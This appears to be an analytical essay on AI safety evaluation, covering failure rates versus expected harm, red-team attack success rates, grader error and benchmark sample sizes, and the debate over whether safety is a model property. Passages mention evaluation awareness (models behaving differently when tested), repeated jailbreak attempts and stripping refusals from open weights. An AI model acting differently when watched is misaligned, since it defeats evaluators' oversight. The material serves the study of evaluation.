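# What an AI model tends to do and how much harm its use causes: two questions in evaluation

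## The two questions and the arithmetic that links them

AI evaluation means testing a model, usually before its release, to learn whether people can safely use it. Some evaluators want to know what the model can do, or how it tends to respond to a given kind of request. Others want to know how much harm will follow once people use it.

Some people who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, are thinking of suicide. One question is how the model behind ChatGPT responds when a user hints at such thoughts. Another is how many people come to harm because of how it responds. That number also depends on how many people have these conversations, so a model that handles them well but has millions of them may do more harm than a model that handles them badly but has very few.

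Figures that bear on both questions appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is a fact about the people who use ChatGPT. The company also ran its new model through more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and an automated grader passed 91% of the responses, against 77% for the previous model. It did the same for two neighbouring subjects, and for all three it estimated how far bad responses had fallen in real traffic. Subtracting the pass rates from 100 puts the results side by side:

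| Subject | Share of all messages | Failures on the hard test, old and new model | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 23%, then 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.01% | 73%, then 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.03% | 50%, then 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For suicide, the results from the test and from real conversations agree fairly well. For the other two subjects, the model improved more on the test than with real users. No column gives the number of people harmed. Estimating that would require the absolute rate of bad responses in real conversations and some knowledge of how those responses affected the people who read them.

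OpenAI warns that small differences in method change such estimates a good deal when the events are this rare. Suppose a detector catches every message with signs of suicidal thinking and wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. If 0.05% of messages show such signs, the detector would still raise about two false alarms for every true one.

### What the terms mean

A model's *disposition*, or *propensity*, is what it tends to do under specified inputs, while its *capability* is what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to do so. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. A model has a disposition even if no one ever sends the inputs, just as a glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. The same is true of capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released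 with the model, GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, but how many users will ask it to is a separate question.

Capabilities and propensities call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the S-shaped logistic function. The chance of success always rises with θ. But a model can have too much or too little of a propensity such as caution, so the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one. Success is then likely only within a band of propensity levels, which differs from task to task.

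One of their examples shows why this matters for reading test scores. A model that prefers red objects is asked to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong preference. A model with a mild preference will fail most of a hundred choices of the first kind and hardly any of the second, even though its disposition is the same in both tests. The *failure rate*, the share of responses that a fixed grading procedure marks as bad, therefore depends on both the model and the *test distribution*, the mix of inputs that the evaluator chose. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make this criticism of the usual single-number scores for bias, toxicity and the like.

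The grading procedure also affects the results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 responses from each model. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14%. How the two compare depends on whether the test's designers choose to count gibberish as a failure.

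The *deployment population* is the people who will use a model or be affected by it, together with the requests they make and the settings they make them in. *Prevalence* is how often a kind of request, user or failure occurs in real use. *Severity* is how much damage one failure does if it does any. The *baseline* is what would have happened without the model. Someone who gets a dangerous recipe from a chatbot might have found it with a search engine, in which case the chatbot has added little. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

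### From failure rates to harm

With these terms the link between the two questions is a matter of multiplication:

expected harm = Σ (number of inputs × chance of a bad response × chance that the response hurts someone × severity) − baseline

The sum is taken over kinds of input because all four factors differ between, say, a request for a recipe and a plea for help. A test of a model measures the chance of a bad response for the kinds of input the evaluator thought to include. The other factors have to come from elsewhere: the number of inputs from traffic logs or surveys, the chance of injury and its severity from studies of users or from medical and legal records, and the baseline from people who do without the model. Because the factors are multiplied, an analyst who overestimates the prevalence of a request tenfold also overestimates the harm from it tenfold, however carefully someone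 measured the failure rate.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of the formula, failure rate × prevalence × severity, and analysts of deliberate misuse use a related one with four factors. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Yu and colleagues observe that current safety benchmarks report only the failure rate. Of the 210 they reviewed, 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and fails. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues' formula has no baseline, so it counts all harm done through a model, including harm that would have happened anyway.

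Even the one factor that a test does measure, the failure rate, depends on how the test is run. Many evaluations are *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen because they are likely to make the model fail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes evaluations as serving two "intertwined goals": to see how a model responds in situations that will almost never arise, and to help find out which misbehaviours will arise and how often. A test built for rare situations is poorly suited to measuring frequency. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says that it built its main set of hard prompts around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also runs these tests on the model without the safeguards that surround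 it in the product. The failure rate that users meet therefore differs from the published one, both because users ask different things and because the product has safeguards. The measured rate may also be affected by *evaluation awareness*. If a model recognises that someone is testing it, it may behave differently, and then the rate may not hold even for the same words from a real user.

The chance that a bad response hurts someone seems to depend on the user as well as the response. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading chatbots to ordinary questions about health and money, and had another language model rate how safe each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7. With no information about the user, the rating model gave the answers about 5, "safe". With a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone poor, isolated and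 chronically ill, it gave the same answers about 3, "somewhat unsafe". Nobody checked these ratings systematically against human judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it appeared for all three chatbots and in both subjects. A test that records only the text of a response will miss this difference in risk between users.

### Two models and a reversal

An invented example shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Suppose people hold 1 billion conversations a week with a chatbot, and 1 in 100,000 of these resembles a case from a stress test. The developer can run the chatbot on either model A or model B.

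| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on stress cases | 20% | 5% |
| Failures among 10,000 stress cases a week | 2,000 | 500 |
| Failure rate on ordinary conversations | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures among the other 999,990,000 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| All failures in a week | about 3,000 | about 10,500 |
| Harm, if a stress failure is 100 times as severe | about 201,000 units | about 60,000 units |

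On the stress test, B looks four times safer than A. In use, B produces three and a half times as many failures, because ordinary conversations outnumber stress cases by 100,000 to one and B's failure rate on them, though tiny, applies to nearly a billion conversations. The last row reverses the order again. It counts one failure in an ordinary conversation as one unit of harm and assumes that every failure is equally likely to hurt someone. If a failure with a suicidal user is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, A's 2,000 failures on stress cases far outweigh all the other failures, and B is the better choice.

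The models tie when a stress failure is six times as severe as an ordinary one. Two developers who accept every test result can therefore still disagree, since one who puts the ratio at three should prefer A and one who puts it at ten should prefer B. If all failures are equally severe, B becomes the better model once stress cases make up more than about six in 100,000 conversations. The baseline is the same for both models, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it does matter when the developer decides whether to release either.

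Evaluators prefer the stress test because it takes far fewer prompts to show a difference between the models. A thousand stress prompts would produce about 200 failures from A and 50 from B, while a thousand ordinary conversations would most likely produce none from either. The evaluator would need about a million ordinary conversations to expect ten failures from B and one from A. In this example, the failure rate in ordinary use determines the total number of failures, but it takes far more conversations to measure.

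Multiplying the test's failure rate by the volume of traffic puts all inputs into one class, so it gives the right number of failures only if real users send the same mix of prompts as the evaluator did. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* contains a formula of this kind (expected failures = number of queries × failure probability) and shows how models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in failures at scale. Applied to the stress results above, the formula would predict 200 million failures a week for A, but the true figure is 3,000.

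### The same arithmetic with real figures

Yu and colleagues applied this calculation to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They took its refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024, counted every request it did not refuse as a failure, and took the prevalence of each kind of request from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 15.2% of sexual ones, a sevenfold difference, but sexual requests were over 100 times as common. Multiplying failure rate by prevalence gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. Prompts about violence and extremism had the highest failure rate, 19.4%, but led to only a sixth as many failures as sexual ones. (The paper's table roughly swaps the failures per query for these last two categories,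 which contradicts its own formula and appendix.) The calculation leaves out severity, which could change the order again, since many sexual conversations hurt nobody.

They also converted one failure rate into an expected legal cost. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of the attempts to elicit it in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. About 1% of WildChat queries show patterns of a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. Perhaps 0.2% of alleged infringements end in court, and a platform with 1,000 daily users handles about 3.65 million queries a year. Multiplying these figures gives a little under half a lawsuit a year. At a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year.

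Some of these inputs are weak, as the authors say. They had no figure for jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they used the figure for jailbreaks of every kind. The award is also the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and a few very large awards pull the true average well above it (more than ten times, if the awards follow a log-normal distribution). Still, the calculation shows that very little of the uncertainty comes from the benchmark. With the same model, a platform with a thousand times as many users would face a thousand times the cost.

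A more recent study by Yu and colleagues comes close to the reversal in the invented example. They tested chatbots on scenarios about American teenagers in mental distress, then weighted the results by how many teenagers each product was likely to reach. For suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share of use they put at 59%, against 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Since that is a twentyfold difference in use, Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat worse per conversation. These figures would give a parent choosing a chatbot for one child some reason to prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, while a health agency deciding which company to call first would choose OpenAI. Yu and colleagues say the burden figure is meant for setting priorities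 and doesn't estimate the chance of harm or the number of teenagers harmed.

Yu and colleagues report an objection to such products from Dobbe, a researcher in system safety, who argues that AI failures grow out of interactions between people, institutions and software, and that multiplying the failure probabilities of components can give false assurance. They reply that this is also true of nuclear plants and aircraft, where engineers use probabilistic estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. That seems a fair defence of rough comparisons, though hardly of precise figures. They also concede that harm need not grow in proportion to failures, since twice as many bad responses to extremists may do far more than twice the damage.

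### Hazard and risk

Public health has separate words for the two questions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), publishes monographs on whether particular agents cause cancer. The preamble to the series (IARC, 2019) defines a cancer *hazard* as an agent that can cause cancer, and a cancer *risk* as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. The monographs identify hazards, although their title referred to the evaluation of "risk" for nearly half a century, until the agency changed it in 2019.

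This confusion arose publicly in 2015, when IARC placed processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", alongside tobacco and asbestos. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015) explains that the groups describe how strong the evidence is that an agent causes cancer, and that agents in the same group are not equally dangerous. By the estimates it cites, diets high in processed meat accounted for about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, and tobacco for about 1 million. Red meat went into a lower group, 2A, because the evidence that it causes cancer was weaker. Yet WHO notes that if the link is causal, diets high in red meat could account for 50,000 deaths a year, more than processed meat.

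A small risk to each person can cause a lot of harm when many people face it. In a question-and-answer video from IARC (2015), Kurt Straif, who headed the monographs programme, said the risk from these meats was small but important for public health because so many people eat them. Similarly, a low failure rate can produce many failures across a billion conversations.

IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) reports two expert bodies' answers to the two questions for aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks. IARC classed it as possibly carcinogenic. JECFA, an expert committee on food additives run jointly by WHO and the UN's food agency, kept its advice that a daily intake of up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight is safe. A 70 kg adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed that. The findings do not conflict,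 because only JECFA's depends on how much people consume.

Finding that a model can help with a cyberattack is like an IARC classification in that it establishes that harm is possible. A failure rate adds more information, like the strength of a substance's effect at a given dose. Neither includes exposure. Unlike people exposed to a carcinogen, though, some chatbot users search for the prompt that makes the model fail, and they return to the one that works. The number of harmful inputs in the formula therefore depends in part on the model, so an analyst cannot simply carry it over from an older model to a new one.

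Safety engineers use the word "hazard" a little differently. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a hazard as a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. On the engineering view the paper describes, one can assess risk or benefit only in the context of use. For example, the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. Whether safety can be a property of a model at all is disputed.

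There is still a good case for identifying hazards. IARC identifies them even when the risk appears low, because exposure may be widespread at low levels and because nobody has measured it in many populations. Both reasons apply to an AI model just before its release, when its developer can test what it does but has not yet seen what people will ask it to do.

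## Is safety a property of the model? The arguments

The best-known case for answering "no" comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), they argue that with few exceptions nobody can say whether an AI is safe without first specifying a context. The essay is mainly about misuse, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

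1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. A person who means harm can hide that purpose from the model, along with anything that would give it away.
3. The model therefore lacks the information it would need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
4. So it will either help some misusers or refuse many honest users, and the main defences have to be outside it.

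Narayanan and Kapoor's leading example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open a link, but a manager might send the same words. What makes the email malicious is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Disinformation raises much the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

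They draw four recommendations from this. Defences against misuse should mostly be where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses are. Anyone assessing a release should consider its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. Testers who attack a model to find its failures, a practice called *red teaming*, should stop asking whether people can misuse the model, since they always can, and instead give early warning of what attackers can now do with the best AI. Finally, outsiders should lead red teaming, because a developer that builds the strongest attack it can may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

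The claim that a misuser can withhold context seems to me the strongest part of the argument, and it still holds. Many AI systems can now open web pages and read a user's files, so they see more context than a chatbot did in 2024. That helps against careless misusers, but a careful one can still choose what to show. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from reviewing an account's whole history, because an analyst can compare hundreds of queries and may also have evidence from an actual attack.

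### When a refusal is worth its cost

The conclusion about refusals is less secure, because it depends on numbers that differ from one kind of request to another. Let *p* be the share of such requests that come from misusers, *H* the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *C* the cost of a refusal to an honest user. Refusing them all does more good than harm if

pH > (1 − p)C

Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a phisher. Refusing these requests is then worthwhile only if the expected harm prevented per phisher refused (*H*) is more than about 10,000 times the cost to each legitimate user refused (*C*). *H* is probably far smaller than that, since the phisher can write the email by hand or use another model. Now suppose one in a million questions about some step in handling a virus comes from a would-be bioterrorist, and a refusal costs an honest biologist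 $10 of working time. Refusing is then worthwhile if it prevents more than about $10 million of expected harm per would-be bioterrorist refused. That figure is plausible for a step that would bring someone appreciably closer to starting a pandemic.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that information about pathogens is already on the internet, that the hard part is the laboratory work, and that most questions about that work concern ordinary biology. They say a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helps a bioterrorist. But a developer doesn't need a guarantee, and can have the model refuse only the few questions for which *p* or *H* is highest. Their argument shows that no useful model can rule out misuse entirely, but it doesn't show that refusals achieve little.

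They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are bad whatever anyone does with them, so refusing to make them deprives no honest user of anything that matters. They originally also made an exception for sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know who has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nudity, because users would lose much less than if it blocked all emails.

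The inequality also shows that where to put a safeguard and what evidence justifies it are separate questions, which the debate tends to conflate. Refusal training changes the model, but the case for it depends partly on *p*, which describes the model's users. A developer that trains a model to refuse without knowing who sends the requests is guessing at *p*, one of the three numbers in the inequality.

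### Protections in the model and around it

In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agrees with several of the essay's points but rejects its general claim. O'Keefe argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that deciding which takes skill and careful thought. O'Keefe considers blanket statements that rule out either approach unhelpful.

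The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming and training models to behave well are useful but not enough, and O'Keefe doesn't claim that they are enough. They still disagree about how much harm the model itself can prevent. No general argument is likely to settle this, because the answer is different for phishing and for viruses.

Readers of AI Snake Oil raised a more damaging objection in the comments. One wrote that the essay conflates the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot pose a danger. Another asked about a model that does something malicious unprompted by its user. The argument from hidden context fails there, because no misuser is hiding anything. Evaluators can test the model itself for how readily it acts against its users, because that is a disposition, but how much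 damage it could do depends on what the system lets it access. The essay is mainly about misuse, so the objection counts against its title more than its reasoning.

McDermid and colleagues mark this division by calling work on the general-purpose model *upstream* safety and work on a particular system in its setting *downstream* safety. Downstream safety is the older tradition and has mostly dealt with physical harm. They restate some upstream ideas in downstream terms and look for a "confluence" of the two.

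*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety emerges from a whole system and never belongs to one component. According to the paper, a mechanism that keeps a model within its developer's rules may help with safety but does not establish it, because the system around the model can still be unsafe.

The builder of the downstream system may still be unable to ensure its safety alone. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) deals with safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shares Leveson's view of safety, but lists model updates outside the system owner's control among the reasons why the usual methods of assurance fail. If a hospital has carefully tested its triage assistant and the supplier then changes the model, the hospital needs some assurance about the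 model itself.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) makes a related case for using several layers. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, alter the trained model, or filter the finished product's inputs and outputs. The paper recommends combining all three because each fails in its own way when used alone.

### Where an average over users misleads

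Even an accurate forecast of failures in ordinary use can be the wrong figure to rely on, especially when an attacker keeps searching for a prompt that works. If each attempt to get round a refusal has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker who learns from each attempt will need fewer, and can then publish the prompt that worked. For this kind of threat, an evaluator should report how much time, skill and money it takes to find a failure. The average failure rate across all users may be as low as one in a million, but it doesn't measure the risk to the attacker's victims.

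The harm attackers cause also depends on which other models are available, because they can choose among models as well as prompts. If one developer strengthens its model's refusals, some attackers will move to a model with weaker refusals. The harm recorded for the developer's model will then fall by more than total harm does.

Another difficulty is that every copy of a model has the same dispositions. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI assistant, and any given model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets outsiders take control of it. If the companies use 1,000 independently built models, about ten assistants will have the flaw, give or take three. If they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 assistants have the flaw and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of flawed assistants is ten in both cases. But the harm may be much worse if 1,000 companies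 lose control of their assistants in the same week than if ten do so each week for a hundred weeks, because repair crews and substitutes run out. The expected-harm formula can account for this only if the analyst enters the joint failure as a separate event with its own severity.

Real copies are not quite this uniform, because companies give them different instructions, tools and filters. Uniformity also helps developers that run the model on their own servers, because they can repair every copy at once.

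The developer cannot do that once it has released the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. People who download them can keep their copies, remove any filter around the model and train it further to undo its refusals. The developer also cannot see their queries. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that monitoring is a notable advantage of closed models, and propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That requirement would cover companies that offer an open model as a service, but hardly a person running one at home.

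They prefer to judge a release by its marginal risk, but such a judgement can go out of date as models improve. With colleagues, they had judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of security flaws and substantial for non-consensual sexual images. The judgement about security flaws concerned the models of early 2024, and an open model that matched GPT-6 Astra at finding such flaws would need a fresh assessment. A developer deciding whether to publish weights is also deciding for future users, who will have tools that nobody has built yet. Logs of present use cannot cover those users, so evidence of what the model can do stays relevant for longer.

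### The glass that nobody strikes

A model can have a harmful disposition that has never shown up in real use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A glass that never leaves the cupboard is still fragile. Similarly, a model could be disposed to supply a recipe for nerve gas to anybody who used the right prompt, even if a year of logs contains no such recipe. Developers sometimes answer an alarming test result by observing that nothing of the kind has happened in real use, but this alone does not refute a claim about the model's disposition. The logs do count against the claim if many users sent that prompt and the model refused every time. They are also directly relevant to estimating expected harm.

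The obvious definition of a fragile thing, as one that would break if struck, has counterexamples that fit AI rather well. A glass in packing material would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the glass's disposition to break. A filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers likewise masks the model's disposition to give them, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter. In another counterexample, a device makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so an electrician who tests the wire by touching it will wrongly conclude that it was never live. Evaluation awareness can mislead an evaluator in a similar way. However, the device protects everyone who touches the wire, while a model's good behaviour under test protects only the evaluator.

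Choi and Gundersen reject the usual description of the packed glass. They hold that it is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Specifying the conditions in this way is good practice in evaluation, whichever side is right. "The model is unsafe" doesn't specify which inputs and safeguards are meant, just as "fragile" doesn't specify whether twisting counts. An evaluator can check a more specific claim, such as "The model without its filter gives working instructions in 30% of attempts with this prompt." Without such detail, a claim about dispositions can be trivial, since almost any model will produce almost any sentence if a user asks it to repeat it.

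The philosopher David Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic, so that a perfect duplicate of a thing has the same ones. Others dispute this, because a key can lose its power to open a door when someone changes the lock, though nothing about the key has changed. A model's tendency to write a convincing email on request is like the fragility of the glass, and copies of the weights share it. Its power to help defraud a company is more like the key's, because a better email scanner can remove it without anyone changing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is right about powers that depend on circumstances outside the model, and most of the harms they discuss depend on such powers.

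### Two kinds of duty in the EU AI Act

European law is not based on only one of the two approaches. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*) and attaches many of its duties to particular uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants has duties it would not have if it used the same model to suggest recipes.

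Other duties apply to *general-purpose models*, whatever anyone later builds with them. The European Commission says in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that this is because such models form the basis of many downstream systems. The most demanding of these duties, which include adversarial testing, apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the Commission's current text of Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised thresholds of this kind as arbitrary. The Commission also considers a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter reproduces, include the number of registered end-users and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access.

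The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk uses do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

The same regulation bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies to the case that Narayanan and Kapoor reclassified, in which the model has no way to get information about who has consented. The regulation's preamble allows developers to build the technical capability. If a system is meant for making intimate images, its provider should include a reliable way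 to collect and demonstrate the subject's consent, so that the missing information comes from outside the model. Providers of other systems break the ban if their systems lack adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, but also filters, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must make corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the preamble expressly mentions open-source releases.

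## What benchmark and red-team scores say about real use

The adversarial testing that EU law requires for the most capable models usually produces a failure rate, as do most safety benchmarks. Red teams call this rate an *attack success rate*. The same model can get very different scores depending on which prompts and grader the evaluator chooses.

### What goes into a rate

In its safety report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI explained that its recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so the set no longer showed small improvements, and it added a harder one. In the GPT-5 report, OpenAI warned readers to expect lower scores on the new set because it had made the conversations deliberately difficult. Anyone who compared an old model's score on the standard set with a new model's score on the harder set might conclude that safety had got worse.

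Some sets of prompts used to test for harmful behavior include questions that are harmless to answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 prompts labelled harmful, one of which asks how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Ten of the prompts were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, and they considered seven borderline and two harmless. A model can therefore fail the test by giving answers that hurt nobody.

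The measured failure rate depends just as much on the grader. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic graders the same responses from two old Llama models, 520 from each. For the newer model, the graders' failure rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put the rate at 5.0%. The lenient grader, which gave 1.9%, rated the older model as worse, and the strict one, which gave 7.7%, rated it as better. The human found little difference between the models. The lenient grader had missed fake news and fake reviews, and the strict one had flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. Graders also disagreed about a response to a request for fake news, in which the model told a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two flagged it for violence and two others took it for parody.

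The same set of ratings can give different failure rates depending on the cutoff. When a grader scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as failures gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still favour one of them. Let α be the true failure rate, *t* the share of bad responses that the grader catches, and *f* the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate will then be, on average,

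measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the measured failure rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. Their figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first model's bad responses and wrongly flags 16% of its good ones, while for the second model it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Grader errors are more worrying when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader catches 90% of bad responses but wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes.

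The evaluator also decides how many tries to allow. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues for this reason that a harm rate is not a property of the model. It depends on the model together with the way of eliciting responses, the scoring rule, the threat in question and the sampling. Kaur sets three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in deployment from a test:

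1. The test has enough trials to detect the differences that matter.
2. Its inputs represent the inputs that the model will receive in use.
3. Good results carry over to requests that differ in form from those in the test.

Arithmetic determines how many trials are enough. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model fails a share *p* of such prompts, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all 520 is (1 − p)⁵²⁰.

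| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 59% |
| 0.05% | 77% |

Suppose a model passes every prompt, and the evaluator wants to know whether its failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the evaluator initially thought the two rates equally likely, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is instead between 0.1% and 0.05%, the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower, is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. The probability of the higher rate therefore falls only from 50% to 44%.

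The evidence is weak mainly because the failures are rare, and only partly because the two rates are close. Even if we compared a 0.1% failure rate with a rate of zero, the ratio would be 0.59.

Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds by a given factor, when the choice is between some failure rate and half of it:

| Higher failure rate | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
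|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far an evaluator needs to shift the odds depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a hundredfold shift. AdvBench is too small to provide that even at a 1% failure rate. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical ceiling. If that is the limit, no clean benchmark result can shift the odds even twofold when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. It is unknown whether any catastrophic kind of misuse is that rare, and Kaur does not claim that it is.

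A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. For 520 prompts, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A billion conversations could still include up to 5.7 million failures at that rate, and the limit applies only if those conversations resemble the test.

A single failure can even count in a model's favour. One failure in 520 is about 0.2%, so it raises the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% about sevenfold. The same failure favours 0.1% over 0.05%, but only by a factor of 1.5. Kaur correctly says that at a 1% failure rate a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but both results favour the safer model there, so the ratio gives no reason to discount a failure. A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which a clean result cannot rule out.

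These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. If each template yields 25 prompts, and responses to prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The shift is then roughly twofold instead of 14-fold.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. With the number of prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. Many differences between the scores of good models are therefore probably noise.

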